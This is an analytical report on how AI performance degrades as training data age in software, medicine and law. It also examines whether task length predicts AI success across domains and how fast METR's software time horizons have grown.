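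Web search helps less because it tends to find current law even when a question concerns the past. Prior and colleagues also tested newer models on older versions of German statutes. With web search, the models scored 20 to 24 points lower on questions about events before late 2014 than on questions about later events. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) found that models strongly favored newer law in Chinese cases, scoring above 70% when the new law applied and below 25% when the old one did. A simple hint that the version of the law mattered improved the results considerably.

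This preference can make a frozen benchmark understate how well newer AI systems handle current law, even if every question gives its date. Giving the system access to the statutes in force on the relevant date removes much of this error, but only if it looks them up and finds the right ones.

In the Thai study, models often failed at that. Giving them the correct historical text raised their scores by 0.25 points out of 10 where the law had been amended and by 0.79 where it had been repealed. When they had to search for that text themselves, their scores rose by only 0.11 and 0.47. The search tool found the relevant sections 48% of the time, and models that rarely used it gained nothing.

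Case law is harder to keep current than statutes because an overruled judgment stays in the law reports unchanged, while a new version of a statute replaces the old text. A later court can also undermine a judgment without naming it. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) gave language models the text of a US Supreme Court decision and asked which earlier case it had overruled. According to Prior and colleagues, accuracy was lower for nineteenth-century cases and declined as the gap between the two decisions grew. Lawyers use commercial services called citators to flag decisions that later courts have rejected or limited. An AI system could use one too, but it is unclear how much that would help, because the German results come from a legal system based on statutes and may not carry over to countries that rely more on precedent.

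## Comparing the rate of ageing across the three domains

Models trained on software data appear to age fastest and models trained on court decisions slowest, but published results vary too much within each domain to establish a ranking. As its training data aged, a bug-prediction model lost half its skill in about two years, a hospital model in about seven, and a model of Ukrainian court decisions in about 14.

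### A common scale

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, but a macro-F1 of only about 0.33 when there are three equally common categories. To compare such scores, it helps to count only the part above chance. Write C for the chance score, S_old for the score of a model trained on old data, and S_new for the score of a similar model trained on recent data, with both models tested on the same recent cases. The share of its skill that the old model keeps is

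k = (S_old − C) / (S_new − C)

and 1 − k is the share lost to staleness. If the old training data are T years older than the test, the yearly loss is (1 − k)/T. If a model loses the same proportion of its remaining skill every year, it loses half in

half-life = T / log2(1/k)

*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) used a similar yearly score. The researchers kept the test period fixed, varied the age of the training data and fitted a straight line to the performance losses. Their score does not subtract chance-level performance, and it also counts the losses of models trained on data newer than the test.

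In the Ukrainian study, XLM-R Base scored 46.9 on wartime cases after training on decisions from 2008–2013, and 60.3 after training on wartime decisions. With chance at 33.3,

k = (46.9 − 33.3) / (60.3 − 33.3) = 13.6 / 27.0 = 0.50

so the old model has lost half its skill. The old training period is centred on the start of 2011 and the test cases are the latest from 2022–2026, a gap of 14 or 15 years. The recent training data are themselves a little older than the test, and the gap between the two training sets is about 13 years. With T at 14, the yearly loss is 3.5% and the half-life is 14 years.

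This figure is very uncertain. The 46.9 is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and moving it by that much either way gives a half-life of 9 or 23 years. The chance level is debatable too. A model that always gave the same answer would have a macro-F1 of only 16.7, and using that as C raises the half-life to 26 years. The other three versions of XLM-R that Ovcharov tested give half-lives of 6, 8 and 10 years on the same cases.

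The models also did not lose skill at a constant rate. XLM-R Base lost 44% of its skill when its training data came from 2014–2021, about seven years before the test, and 50% when the data was another seven years older. XLM-R Large lost 30% and 70%. The half-lives would be 8 years for Base and 14 for Large if calculated from the 2014–2021 data, but 14 for Base and 8 for Large if calculated from the 2008–2013 data. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) found that losses grew roughly linearly over time in every task it studied. Of the two models here, only XLM-R Large fits that pattern.

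### The three domains side by side

The best available figures for software come from Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues' work on OpenStack. Averaged over their five test quarters, AUROC was 0.718 with training data from the previous quarter and 0.672 with data nine months older. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained language models on monthly snapshots of the web from 2013 to 2024 and tested them on dated software documentation. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual text a higher probability. It has no useful chance level, so it can't be used to calculate a half-life.

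For medicine, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) predicted deaths in *Wild-Time* using records from the Boston hospital that supplies data for many of the clinical studies. They trained a model on 2008–2013 and tested it on later years, then repeated the test with training data from all years. Guo and colleagues studied intensive-care patients at the same hospital and defined the effect of ageing as the gap between an old model's score and that of a model trained on 2017–2019. Their 0.090 for sepsis is therefore the old model's shortfall against the newer one, not a fall from its own earlier score.

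| Domain | Study and task | Old training data | Recent training data | Chance | Years | Skill lost | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues, buggy changes | 0.672 | 0.718 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 21% | 2 years |
| Software | Li and colleagues, PyTorch documentation | | | | | | |
| Medicine | Yao and colleagues, death in hospital | 0.729 | 0.910 | 0.5 | 6 | 44% | 7 years |
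| Medicine | Guo and colleagues, sepsis | | | 0.5 | 9 | | |
| Law | Ovcharov, court outcomes, XLM-R Base | 46.9 | 60.3 | 33.3 | 14 | 50% | 14 years |
| Law | Santosh and colleagues, human rights violations | 47.7 | 52.3 | | | | |

The half-life for sepsis would be about 10 years if the up-to-date model had an AUROC of 0.70, and about 24 years if it had an AUROC of 0.90. For the human rights cases, the chance level is unclear because one case can involve several violations. The researchers also divided the training data by number of documents, not by years.

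### Why the half-lives are hard to compare

The software figure covers only nine months of extra age, while the other two cover six and 14 years. If a model loses most of its performance early, as XLM-R Base did, a short comparison makes ageing look faster. The OpenStack result also depends on the quarters chosen. The first two quarters imply a half-life of about one year, and the last three imply about five years.

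Sudden breaks distort the longer comparisons. The Ukrainian figure spreads the effect of an invasion evenly over 14 years, most of them before it happened. The hospital figure also spans a break. Yao and colleagues predicted deaths only from diagnosis and treatment codes, and American hospitals replaced their coding system in October 2015, in the middle of the test period. Guo and colleagues, who also used laboratory results and bedside measurements, found much less ageing for deaths than for sepsis. The seven-year half-life therefore probably reflects changes in coding more than changes in illness. It is also imprecise, since changing the old model's score by one standard deviation in either direction moves the half-life to as little as 4 years or as much as 16.

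The scale fails completely when an old model does no better than guessing. In one task that Luu and colleagues studied, a model had to tell whether a Republican or a Democrat wrote a tweet. On 2020 tweets, a model trained on 2015 tweets scored 48.4, while one trained on 2020 tweets scored 78.0. Chance is about 50, so k is negative and there is no half-life. One reason for the older model's low score is that Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the reverse was true.

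The prediction tasks also differ, and none of them is writing code, diagnosing a patient or researching a point of law. The models are small (XLM-R Large has 560 million parameters) and work only from their training, whereas GPT-5.1 answered about twice as many questions on amended German law correctly with a dated database as without one. The half-lives are therefore poor estimates of how fast a current AI agent would lose its ability.

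### Studies that cover several fields

*Wild-Time* avoids some of these problems by treating every field the same way. It covers yearbook photos, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and research papers, but not software or law. Yao and colleagues also chose datasets on which performance dropped substantially and gradually, so the results cannot show how fast a typical dataset ages.

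Old training data affected the two hospital tasks very differently. If chance means guessing evenly among the categories, it reduced above-chance skill by 7% on satellite images, 11% on headlines, 12% on research papers, 28% on yearbook photos and 44% on deaths in hospital. For readmissions to the same hospital, the model with old training data did slightly better than the one trained on all years (61.3% accuracy versus 57.2%).

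*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tested four types of model on 32 datasets from hospital operations, airlines, finance and weather. The study trained each model on one year of data and measured how its error changed as the model aged. Performance got worse in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs. The paper does not rank the industries, and its hospital data concern waiting times, not diagnosis.

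Vela and colleagues found that different models can age differently on the same data. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then began to fail, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. They had excluded datasets with abrupt changes, so a visible break in the data does not explain the failure. A domain therefore has no single half-life, because the half-life depends on both the model and the data.

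Only two of the studies compare law with medicine directly, and they point in opposite directions. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2022), in *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift*, trained models to assign topics to British laws, EU laws and biomedical articles. They compared random splits with splits by date:

| Documents | Macro-F1, random split | Macro-F1, split by date | Difference |
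|---|---|---|---|
| UK legislation, 18 topics | 87.5 | 75.3 | 12.2 |
| EU legislation, 21 topics | 76.5 | 64.4 | 12.1 |
| Biomedical articles, 16 topics | 75.9 | 74.9 | 1.0 |

Law appears to age far faster here, but changing the split also changes the test documents. When Santosh and colleagues changed only the age of the training data, the difference for the same 18 topics of UK legislation was 0.34 points. Although that figure somewhat understates the ageing, much of the 12.2 points is probably due to a harder test.

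*ChroKnowledge* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on dated facts and found the fewest changes in law. Among facts that had changed, biomedical ones changed 2.3 times on average between 2020 and 2024, while legal ones, taken from US federal regulations, changed only 1.1 times between 2010 and 2023. These averages are not rates for either field as a whole, because the paper selected equal numbers of changed and unchanged facts. The legal questions also showed the largest gap in performance between changed and unchanged facts, so rare changes can still cause many errors on the questions they affect.

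### Whether software data age fastest

The two-year half-life fits the idea that software data age fastest, but OpenStack is a fast-moving project. Jahanshahi and colleagues found no clear effect of age in four slower projects.

Documentation shows the same contrast. PyTorch is a machine learning library first released in 2016, and NumPy is an older library for numerical computing. With the simplest training method Li and colleagues tried, perplexity was about 19% higher on PyTorch documentation newer than the training data than on PyTorch documentation from the same time. For NumPy, there was no increase. Both figures are adjusted for differences in difficulty between releases. Adding older web pages to the training data improved results on NumPy but worsened them on PyTorch. Some software data age very quickly, then, but no study shows that software as a whole ages faster than medicine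 or law.

Software could age fast and still have a long record of time-horizon measurements, because researchers can freeze the tasks and keep testing new models on them. Progress is also fast compared with the ageing. Suppose an AI agent succeeds on 60% of tasks of some length, it cannot succeed by chance, and its skill has a half-life of two years. With training data one year older, it would succeed on 42%. At a success-length slope β of 0.6, that drop would shorten its time horizon by 1.2 doublings, less than the 1.7 to 3.3 doublings that new models have gained in a year. Nobody has measured such a half-life for an agent, and an agent that reads current documentation should lose less.

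### Differences within a domain

The evidence better supports the claim that ageing varies more within domains than between them. The half-lives in the table differ by a factor of seven. Within software, results range from a half-life of about two years to no clear ageing, and the two hospital tasks in *Wild-Time* differ just as sharply. In law, the Ukrainian models lost half to four-fifths of their skill, while the age of the training data made almost no difference for broad topics of UK legislation. Some of this spread comes from differences in models and methods, not from the data.

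Luu and colleagues used the same method on eight tasks, none from software, medicine or law, and still found large differences, even within the same field. For each year between training and test data, scores fell by 7.72 points for identifying the party behind a tweet but only 0.96 points for classifying the names in tweets. For news articles, they fell by 5.46 points for identifying the publisher and 0.98 for identifying how an article framed its subject. The field did matter when models predicted the text itself, where they aged fastest on tweets and slowest on restaurant reviews.

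Ovcharov argues that ageing in law does not depend on the jurisdiction. Training XLM-R Base first on Swiss judgments improved its scores, but they still fell by about as much between old and wartime Ukrainian cases (21.3 points, compared with 20.3 without the Swiss training). But this test compared scores only on Ukrainian cases, so it cannot show how quickly Swiss legal data age.

A set of chest X-rays may stay usable for a decade, while questions on lung-cancer guidelines can need new answers within months. An average rate of change for medicine would be wrong for both, so a forecaster needs the rate for the tasks in a particular benchmark.

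## Whether task length predicts AI success in each domain

A time horizon is usable only if AI systems fail noticeably more often at long tasks than at short ones. Otherwise, no particular length marks the limit of what they can do, even if the benchmark stays current for decades. Task length predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks but poorly in a large survey of text-based work across the US economy, where legal and healthcare jobs showed no measurable link between task length and success.

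### Time horizons in different domains

Epoch AI responded to METR's 2025 study by arguing that time horizons are domain-specific, with chess as one example. A similar analysis of chess programs would have given early 1990s systems horizons of hours or days, and would give today's programs horizons of decades. The conversion from chess ratings to human time is speculative, but even if these figures are off, anyone who had used chess to predict AI's progress at other work would have been badly wrong.

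In computer use, by contrast, AI systems often failed short tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, people succeeded about 73% of the time and took a median of 112 seconds. The best AI systems of the time scored just over 40%, although their time horizon on software tasks was about an hour.

METR measured these differences in its July 2025 study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which applied the same method to existing benchmarks in other fields. According to a later METR summary, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. Horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. Doubling times were mostly between two and six months, though Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly.

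METR answers the objection about domains by saying that time horizons also grow exponentially outside software, but from different levels. If so, a forecaster might apply software's growth rate to another domain, but never its level. However, the study included no clinical or legal benchmark, and the models it tested are now well over a year old.

The method also failed on some benchmarks. Human time and AI success were only weakly related on questions about videos, and METR considers a horizon uninformative if the success-length slope β is below 0.25. On SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs that each have a price, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although a higher price should usually mean more hours of work. The METR researcher who reported this could not explain it.

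Some benchmarks are too hard to give a measurable time horizon, even though success clearly falls as tasks get longer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 computer tasks, and two annotators each estimated how long they would take, with estimates of up to six hours. GPT-5.5 fully completed 14 of the 70 tasks shorter than 137 minutes, but only one of the 38 longer ones. It completed only 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes, so its 50% horizon must be shorter than most of the tasks in the benchmark, and the data are not enough to determine how much shorter.

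### A survey of ordinary work

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, provide the broadest evidence outside software. They started from O*NET, a US government database that lists what people in each occupation do, and kept the tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. They then used GPT-5 to write realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to do the task.

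The researchers gave the examples to 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. The researchers counted a score of 7 or more as success, which meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The raters also estimated how long the task would take a person. The median estimate was 2.75 hours, and 80% of the estimates were between half an hour and 25 hours.

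The July 2026 version of the paper uses 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 examples. Overall, 60% of the answers were successes. Each tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27, or a β of 0.08 per doubling. At that rate, making a task ten times longer would lower a 60% success rate to 53%. With METR's average β of 0.6, it would fall to 17%.

An April version of the paper, with about 17,000 ratings, put the fall at 0.31 per tenfold increase. It found a statistically significant slope in only six of 22 job families, which are O*NET's broad groups of occupations. With more data, about half of the slopes are significant, so some of the earlier null results came from small samples. But the significant slopes are all shallow, ranging from 0.14 to 0.39 per tenfold increase (a β of 0.04 to 0.12).

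The table shows the three job families closest to law, medicine and software. It gives β per doubling of human time, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors:

| Job family | Success, April | Success, July | β, April | β, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 46.8% | 49.8% | 0.01 ± 0.19 | −0.02 ± 0.12 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 65.9% | 64.9% | 0.06 ± 0.07 | 0.02 ± 0.04 |
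| Computer and mathematical | 55.9% | 55.6% | 0.08 ± 0.05 | 0.09 ± 0.04 |

Legal work had the lowest success rate of any job family in both versions. Its slope is the least certain of the three because the April version had only 250 legal ratings and the July margin of error is still wide, so the true slope could be as steep as the one for computing jobs. Even the upper ends of the July estimates are less than half of METR's minimum of 0.25.

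Computing jobs also fall below that minimum, even though METR found its steep slopes in software, so the flatness must come at least partly from the kind of task in the survey or the way people rated the answers. Length could still predict AI success in law or medicine. A benchmark of long legal research tasks with strict marking might have a much steeper slope than these short written exercises.

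### What a flat slope does to a horizon

Dividing a change in log-odds by β gives the change in the horizon in doublings, so a small β turns small changes in success into huge changes in the horizon. The table compares METR's average slope with the one from the survey:

| Change | Effect at β = 0.6 | Effect at β = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds rise by 0.27 (for example, success rises from 50% to 57%) | Horizon grows 1.4-fold | Horizon grows 10-fold |
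| Success falls from 60% to 55% | Horizon loses 0.34 doublings | Horizon loses 2.5 doublings |
| Required success rate rises from 50% to 80% | Horizon is 5 times shorter | Horizon is about 140,000 times shorter |

The marking standard has an equally extreme effect. Mertens and colleagues fitted separate curves for answers that were at least minimally sufficient (7 or more), at least as good as an average worker's (8 or more), and better than an average worker's (9). Average success across all models was 60%, 49.7% and 27% respectively. Solving each curve for 50% success gives horizons of about 100 hours, 2.6 hours and a fifth of a second. The first is longer than nearly all the tasks in the survey, and the last is shorter than any of them.

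Growth rates can also be misleading. In the July version, the best models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Under the fitted trend, this moderate improvement means that the 50% horizon doubled every 2.7 months, from about 30 hours to about 1,400 hours. That is more than eight months of full-time work, far longer than almost all of the survey's tasks.

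The estimates are also unstable. In the April version, the horizon for the second quarter of 2024 was three hours, a tenth of what the July coefficients imply, and the doubling time was 3.8 months.

AI improved more slowly in the survey than in METR's most recent software results, even though the survey's doubling time was shorter, at 2.7 months rather than 3.6. In the survey, the log-odds of success on a task of fixed length rose by 0.41 a year. With a slope (β) of 0.6, a doubling time of 3.6 months means a rise of 2.0 a year, and one of seven months means a rise of 1.0. Doubling times from two domains are therefore comparable only if the slopes are similar. This weakens METR's reply to Epoch AI, because similar doubling times in different domains need not mean similar progress.

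For the same reason, the number of doublings lost to drift exaggerates the harm to a forecast in a flat domain. A small β makes each loss larger, but it also makes the horizon recover faster, and the two effects cancel out:

delay = fall in log-odds / yearly rise in log-odds

At the survey's rate of improvement, AI would need six months to make up a fall in success from 60% to 55%, compared with 1.2 to 2.4 months at METR's rate. The forecast for the survey's tasks is delayed longer because AI improves at them more slowly, and the slope does not affect the delay.

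Forecasters can avoid the unstable horizon by predicting the success rate for tasks of a given length, as Mertens and colleagues prefer to do. They project that by 2030 the best models will produce acceptable answers on 88% to 97% of most text-based tasks, depending on length. They regard this as an upper bound, since it assumes that progress continues at the same pace despite possible limits on computing power. The trend covers only six quarters, but such a projection is still far more informative than a horizon that already lies outside the range of the data.

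### Why the slopes differ

Errors in human times could flatten a slope by mixing short tasks with long ones. The survey's times are particularly prone to such errors because workers estimated them rather than timing the work. Mertens and colleagues tested this explanation by simulating data with METR's slope and adding random errors to the times. The slope became as flat as the survey's only when the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 5.5. In METR's data, 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, which implies a typical error of about a factor of two. Random error could therefore explain part of the difference in slope, but probably not all of it.

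A mismatch between the estimated time and the task given to the model may matter more. Models could write at most 700 words in response to a prompt of about 150 words. A worker who estimates that a task takes two weeks may be thinking of meetings, research and several drafts, none of which the model has to do. The answer to a "two-week" task could then be about as hard to write as the answer to a "two-hour" one. The simulation does not cover this, because it treats the errors as random.

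The type of work may also differ. METR's tasks have definite right answers, and a single mistake in a long chain of steps can ruin the result. Much office writing is more forgiving. Mertens and colleagues express this idea in a simple model. Suppose a task that takes a person time T contains

N = N₀ × T^γ

critical steps, each of which depends on the ones before, where N₀ is the number of steps in a task of unit length. An AI system succeeds if it gets through all N steps before making a fatal mistake. The number it can get through varies from task to task, and σ measures how much. If the logarithm of that number follows a logistic distribution, the success curve is the familiar one, and its slope is proportional to γ/σ.

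A domain can have a flat slope for two reasons in this model. Longer tasks may add few dependent steps (small γ), as when a longer report has more separate sections. Or success may depend mainly on things other than the number of steps (large σ), such as whether the AI can recall a particular rule. Both reasons seem plausible for legal and medical questions, but the survey cannot distinguish them.

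The two datasets also differ in how the researchers combined models. When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data, the log-odds of success fell by 1.08 for each tenfold increase in human time. That slope is four times as steep as the survey's, but it equals a β of only 0.33, about half of METR's average. The β is probably lower because one curve fitted to models of very different ability is flatter than each model's own curve. In the survey, however, the models' separate curves were not systematically steeper than the combined one. Leaving out the shortest tasks in METR's data only reduced the slope from 1.08 to 0.99.

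In the survey, models from before 2025 and models from 2025 had almost identical slopes, so newer models improved by about the same amount at every task length, which is encouraging for extrapolation. METR also found that a single slope for all models predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a separate slope for each model. As long as the slope stays constant, a forecast of the horizon and a forecast of success at a fixed length describe the same progress.

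### What the curve can't show

People often read the decline in an AI agent's success rate on longer tasks as showing how the agent fails during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) traces this reading to Toby Ord, who observed in 2025 that METR's data fit a constant risk of failure for each minute of human time. Under this assumption, an agent has a half-life. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Later analyses found that success falls more slowly than this on longer tasks, and Ord concluded in 2026 that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

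The paper objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of a benchmark's tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks, 27% on nine-hour tasks and 25% on ten-hour tasks. The risk of failure seems to drop from 28% in the first hour to 7% in the tenth, even though it is constant within each kind of task. This happens because the agent fails at nearly all the long tasks of the harder kind, so the remaining successes come almost entirely from the easier kind.

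The slope β therefore depends on a benchmark's mix of tasks as well as on the AI systems. A forecaster cannot apply the β from software to legal research, or assume that it will hold for tasks ten times longer than any in the data, without evidence that the new tasks have a similar mix of difficulties.

### An uneven slope within software

Even METR's tasks do not get steadily harder for AI as they get longer. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate the difficulty of test questions and the ability of students at the same time. They then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve is almost flat between two and 30 minutes and rises nearly in a straight line elsewhere, so human time still predicts difficulty well overall.

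Allowing for the flat stretch improved predictions on tasks left out of the fit. It substantially changed the estimated horizons of systems that METR had placed between two and 15 minutes, moving some estimates outside METR's margins of error. The old and new success curves are nearly the same for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch is mainly a problem for interpreting growth around the time of GPT-4.

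Whether a system can do a task also depends heavily on features of the task that its length doesn't capture. A system's repeated attempts at the same task all have the same result 83% of the time. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently with the probability given by METR's curve, this would happen about 60% of the time.

Estimates of the longest horizons can depend on short tasks that seem irrelevant. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only added successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% later. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Errors of this size are small compared with those in the survey, because the slope is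 still steep.

Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for judging whether a time horizon is valid, which can be paraphrased as follows:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work that people want to know about?
2. Can one number for each task's difficulty and one for each system's ability describe the results well?
3. Does human time mean the same thing for every task, and is it measured accurately?
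4. Does human time predict whether AI succeeds?
5. Does a doubling of human time mean the same increase in difficulty at every length?

Their analysis assumes that the answers to the first three questions are yes and tests the last two. Ageing data mainly affects the first question, because old tasks gradually stop representing current work. METR's video benchmarks and most of the survey fail the fourth, while METR's software tasks pass it but fail the fifth between two and 30 minutes. Even if legal questions stayed correct for a century, their time horizon would be meaningless if their length did not predict AI success.

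Such a domain could still have a measurable trend. Nguyen and Fithian's method gives each AI system an ability score, which depends on how many tasks it solves and how hard they are. After rescaling, the scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, so METR's trend can also be read as a trend in ability. Researchers could chart similar scores for law or medicine, even where task length doesn't predict success. But the scores have no natural unit, so they could show that AI is improving steadily at legal research, but not when it will be able to do a month of a lawyer's work.

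## How steady the growth rate has been in software

Growth in software time horizons has sped up. METR put the doubling time at seven months in March 2025, about four months in January 2026 and 3.6 months in November 2026. It changed its tasks between these estimates, and the change may account for part of the difference. The doubling time since early 2025 was very probably shorter than seven months, but the data can't distinguish 3.6 months from five.

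### Three estimates and three sets of tasks

| Published | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 tasks | 2019 to 2025 | 7 months |
| January 2026 (Time Horizon 1.1) | 228 tasks, after METR added longer ones and removed some flawed ones | Since 2023 | About 4 months |
| November 2026 | Much longer and more open-ended tasks added | Current rate | 3.6 months |

METR revised the tasks because they were becoming too easy for models. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), and by February 2026 models had nearly saturated Time Horizon 1.1 too. The third estimate comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable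 answers.

Growth seems to have sped up before METR changed any tasks. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The 2025 figure, 4.4 months, is close to what Time Horizon 1.1 later gave for the period since 2023. For models released in 2025 alone, Time Horizon 1.1 gave about three months. This shorter estimate could come from the new tasks or from models released after August.

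Results from Time Horizon 1.1 were fairly easy to link to those from the original tasks because METR publishes results under both versions, and the version 1.0 results cover models released up to November 2025. Adding long tasks should also have little effect on the horizons of weak models such as GPT-4, which has a horizon of about four minutes and fails at ten-hour tasks under either version.

The November 2026 tasks are harder to link to the older ones, because the older tasks could barely measure the models that can do the new ones. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours on Time Horizon 1.1, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or 13 months of progress at the latest growth rate.

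Choices in the analysis also matter more near the top of the range. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. A 20% cut is 0.32 doublings. If it applied only to the newest model in a year of three doublings, the measured doubling time for that year would rise from 4.0 to 4.5 months.

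Better measurements at this length would take many hours of skilled work. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts in the 2025 study combined. Human times for long tasks are therefore more often guesses. Nguyen and Fithian report that even in the data for Time Horizon 1.1, METR had to use an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks.

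### Testing past extrapolations

In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about one hour. The next 20 months provide a test of the growth rates that forecasters could have chosen then:

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours |
| 4 months | 32 hours |
| 3.6 months | 47 hours |

The reported 27 hours is much closer to the prediction based on a four-month doubling time. This supports extrapolation, because METR had already suggested in July 2025 that the doubling time might have fallen to four months during 2024. But METR's main estimate at the time was seven months, and a forecaster who relied on it would have been wrong by a factor of almost four.

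Going from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months implies a doubling time of 4.2 months, not 3.6. The result depends heavily on the starting point. The doubling time is 4.9 months if measured from OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025 with a horizon of 110 minutes. The 27-hour model may have come out some time before the November report, which would make both figures slightly too long. A line fitted to many models is less sensitive to the choice of starting model and to errors in release dates than a line through two points.

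The change of tasks adds more uncertainty. If the people who timed the new tasks were up to 2.3 times faster or slower than those who timed the old ones, 27 hours could be between 12 and 62 hours on the old scale, and the doubling time since March 2025 could be between 3.4 and 5.6 months. For the doubling time to be seven months, the new tasks would have to inflate measured horizons by a factor of 3.7. That is possible, but nothing suggests an error that large in that direction.

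Individuals' forecasts have been both too high and too low. Before 2025, Greenblatt saw reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

In January 2026, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.6 made this forecast look too low within weeks, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* Cotra called the software forecasts much too conservative. But the horizon reported in November was 27 hours, close to the original median.

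One explanation is that growth slowed after February. Going from 12 to 27 hours in about nine months would mean a doubling time of nearly eight months. Another is that Opus 4.6's true horizon was near the bottom of its confidence interval, in which case the doubling time was about four months. A third is that the new tasks give shorter horizons than the old ones would have. Comparing the two numbers doesn't show which explanation is right, so neither the alarm in March nor the apparent accuracy in November is much evidence for or against Cotra's forecast.

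### How errors in human times affect the growth rate

METR treats the time each task takes humans as exactly known. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 2026 accounted for uncertainty from failed human attempts, averages based on few attempts, and guessed times for tasks nobody completed. This widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by only 14%. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, which would put the latest estimate between about 3.2 and 4.0 months.

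An error in the task times that grows with task length could distort the growth rate more, but ErnestScribbler lacked the unpublished data needed to test for one. Suppose METR's times are right for one-minute tasks but half as long as they should be for 17-hour tasks, because unusually fast people did the longer ones. The two lengths are ten doublings apart on METR's scale and 11 on the corrected one. If the error grew evenly with each doubling, the true doubling time would be 9% shorter, or 3.3 months instead of 3.6.

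An error concentrated in the newest tasks would affect recent growth more. If METR's task times were right for the one-hour horizon of March 2025 but half as long as they should be for the 27-hour one, the horizon would have doubled 5.8 times over those 20 months instead of 4.8, and the doubling time would be 3.5 months instead of 4.2. If the people timed on the new tasks were slow, actual growth would be slower than measured.

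### Human times when people work with AI

METR's measure compares AI systems with people, and people are getting faster because they use AI. If METR timed its tasks again every year with people who used the latest tools, the human times would shrink and the growth of AI would look slower. Write r for the number of times people's speed doubles in a year. A true doubling time of d months would then appear as

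d′ = 12 / (12/d − r)

If retimed tasks took half as long each year, r would be 1. A 3.6-month doubling time, or 3.33 doublings a year, would look like 2.33 doublings a year, or 5.1 months. The same drift does more damage where AI improves slowly:

| Yearly gain in human speed | Apparent doubling time if the true one is 3.6 months | If the true one is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 3.9 months | 8.3 months |
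| 1.5-fold | 4.4 months | 10.6 months |
| 2-fold | 5.1 months | 16.8 months |

Gains of this size are plausible on some tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The researchers randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial was small and covered a single task of a kind that AI is especially good at, so the average speed-up across METR's suite is probably lower.

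A frozen benchmark avoids the drift by keeping the original human times. Its horizons then describe hours of unaided work, so a 27-hour horizon no longer means 27 hours for a programmer with AI tools. Allowing AI in the timed attempts would create a worse problem, because a person could hand the whole task to the model being tested. The human time would then be the time spent writing the prompt and checking the answer, and the time horizon would no longer compare what AI can do with what people can do.

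Timed attempts therefore need to exclude AI, or at least hold the permitted tools fixed. Nguyen and Fithian say that people and AI systems received the same instructions and scoring, but mention no rule on whether the people could use AI. It is becoming harder to find people to work without AI. In its *Progress Report*, METR calls its trial of how much AI speeds up software developers "now unreliable". Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Others ran several AI agents at once, so the time spent on any one task was hard to define.

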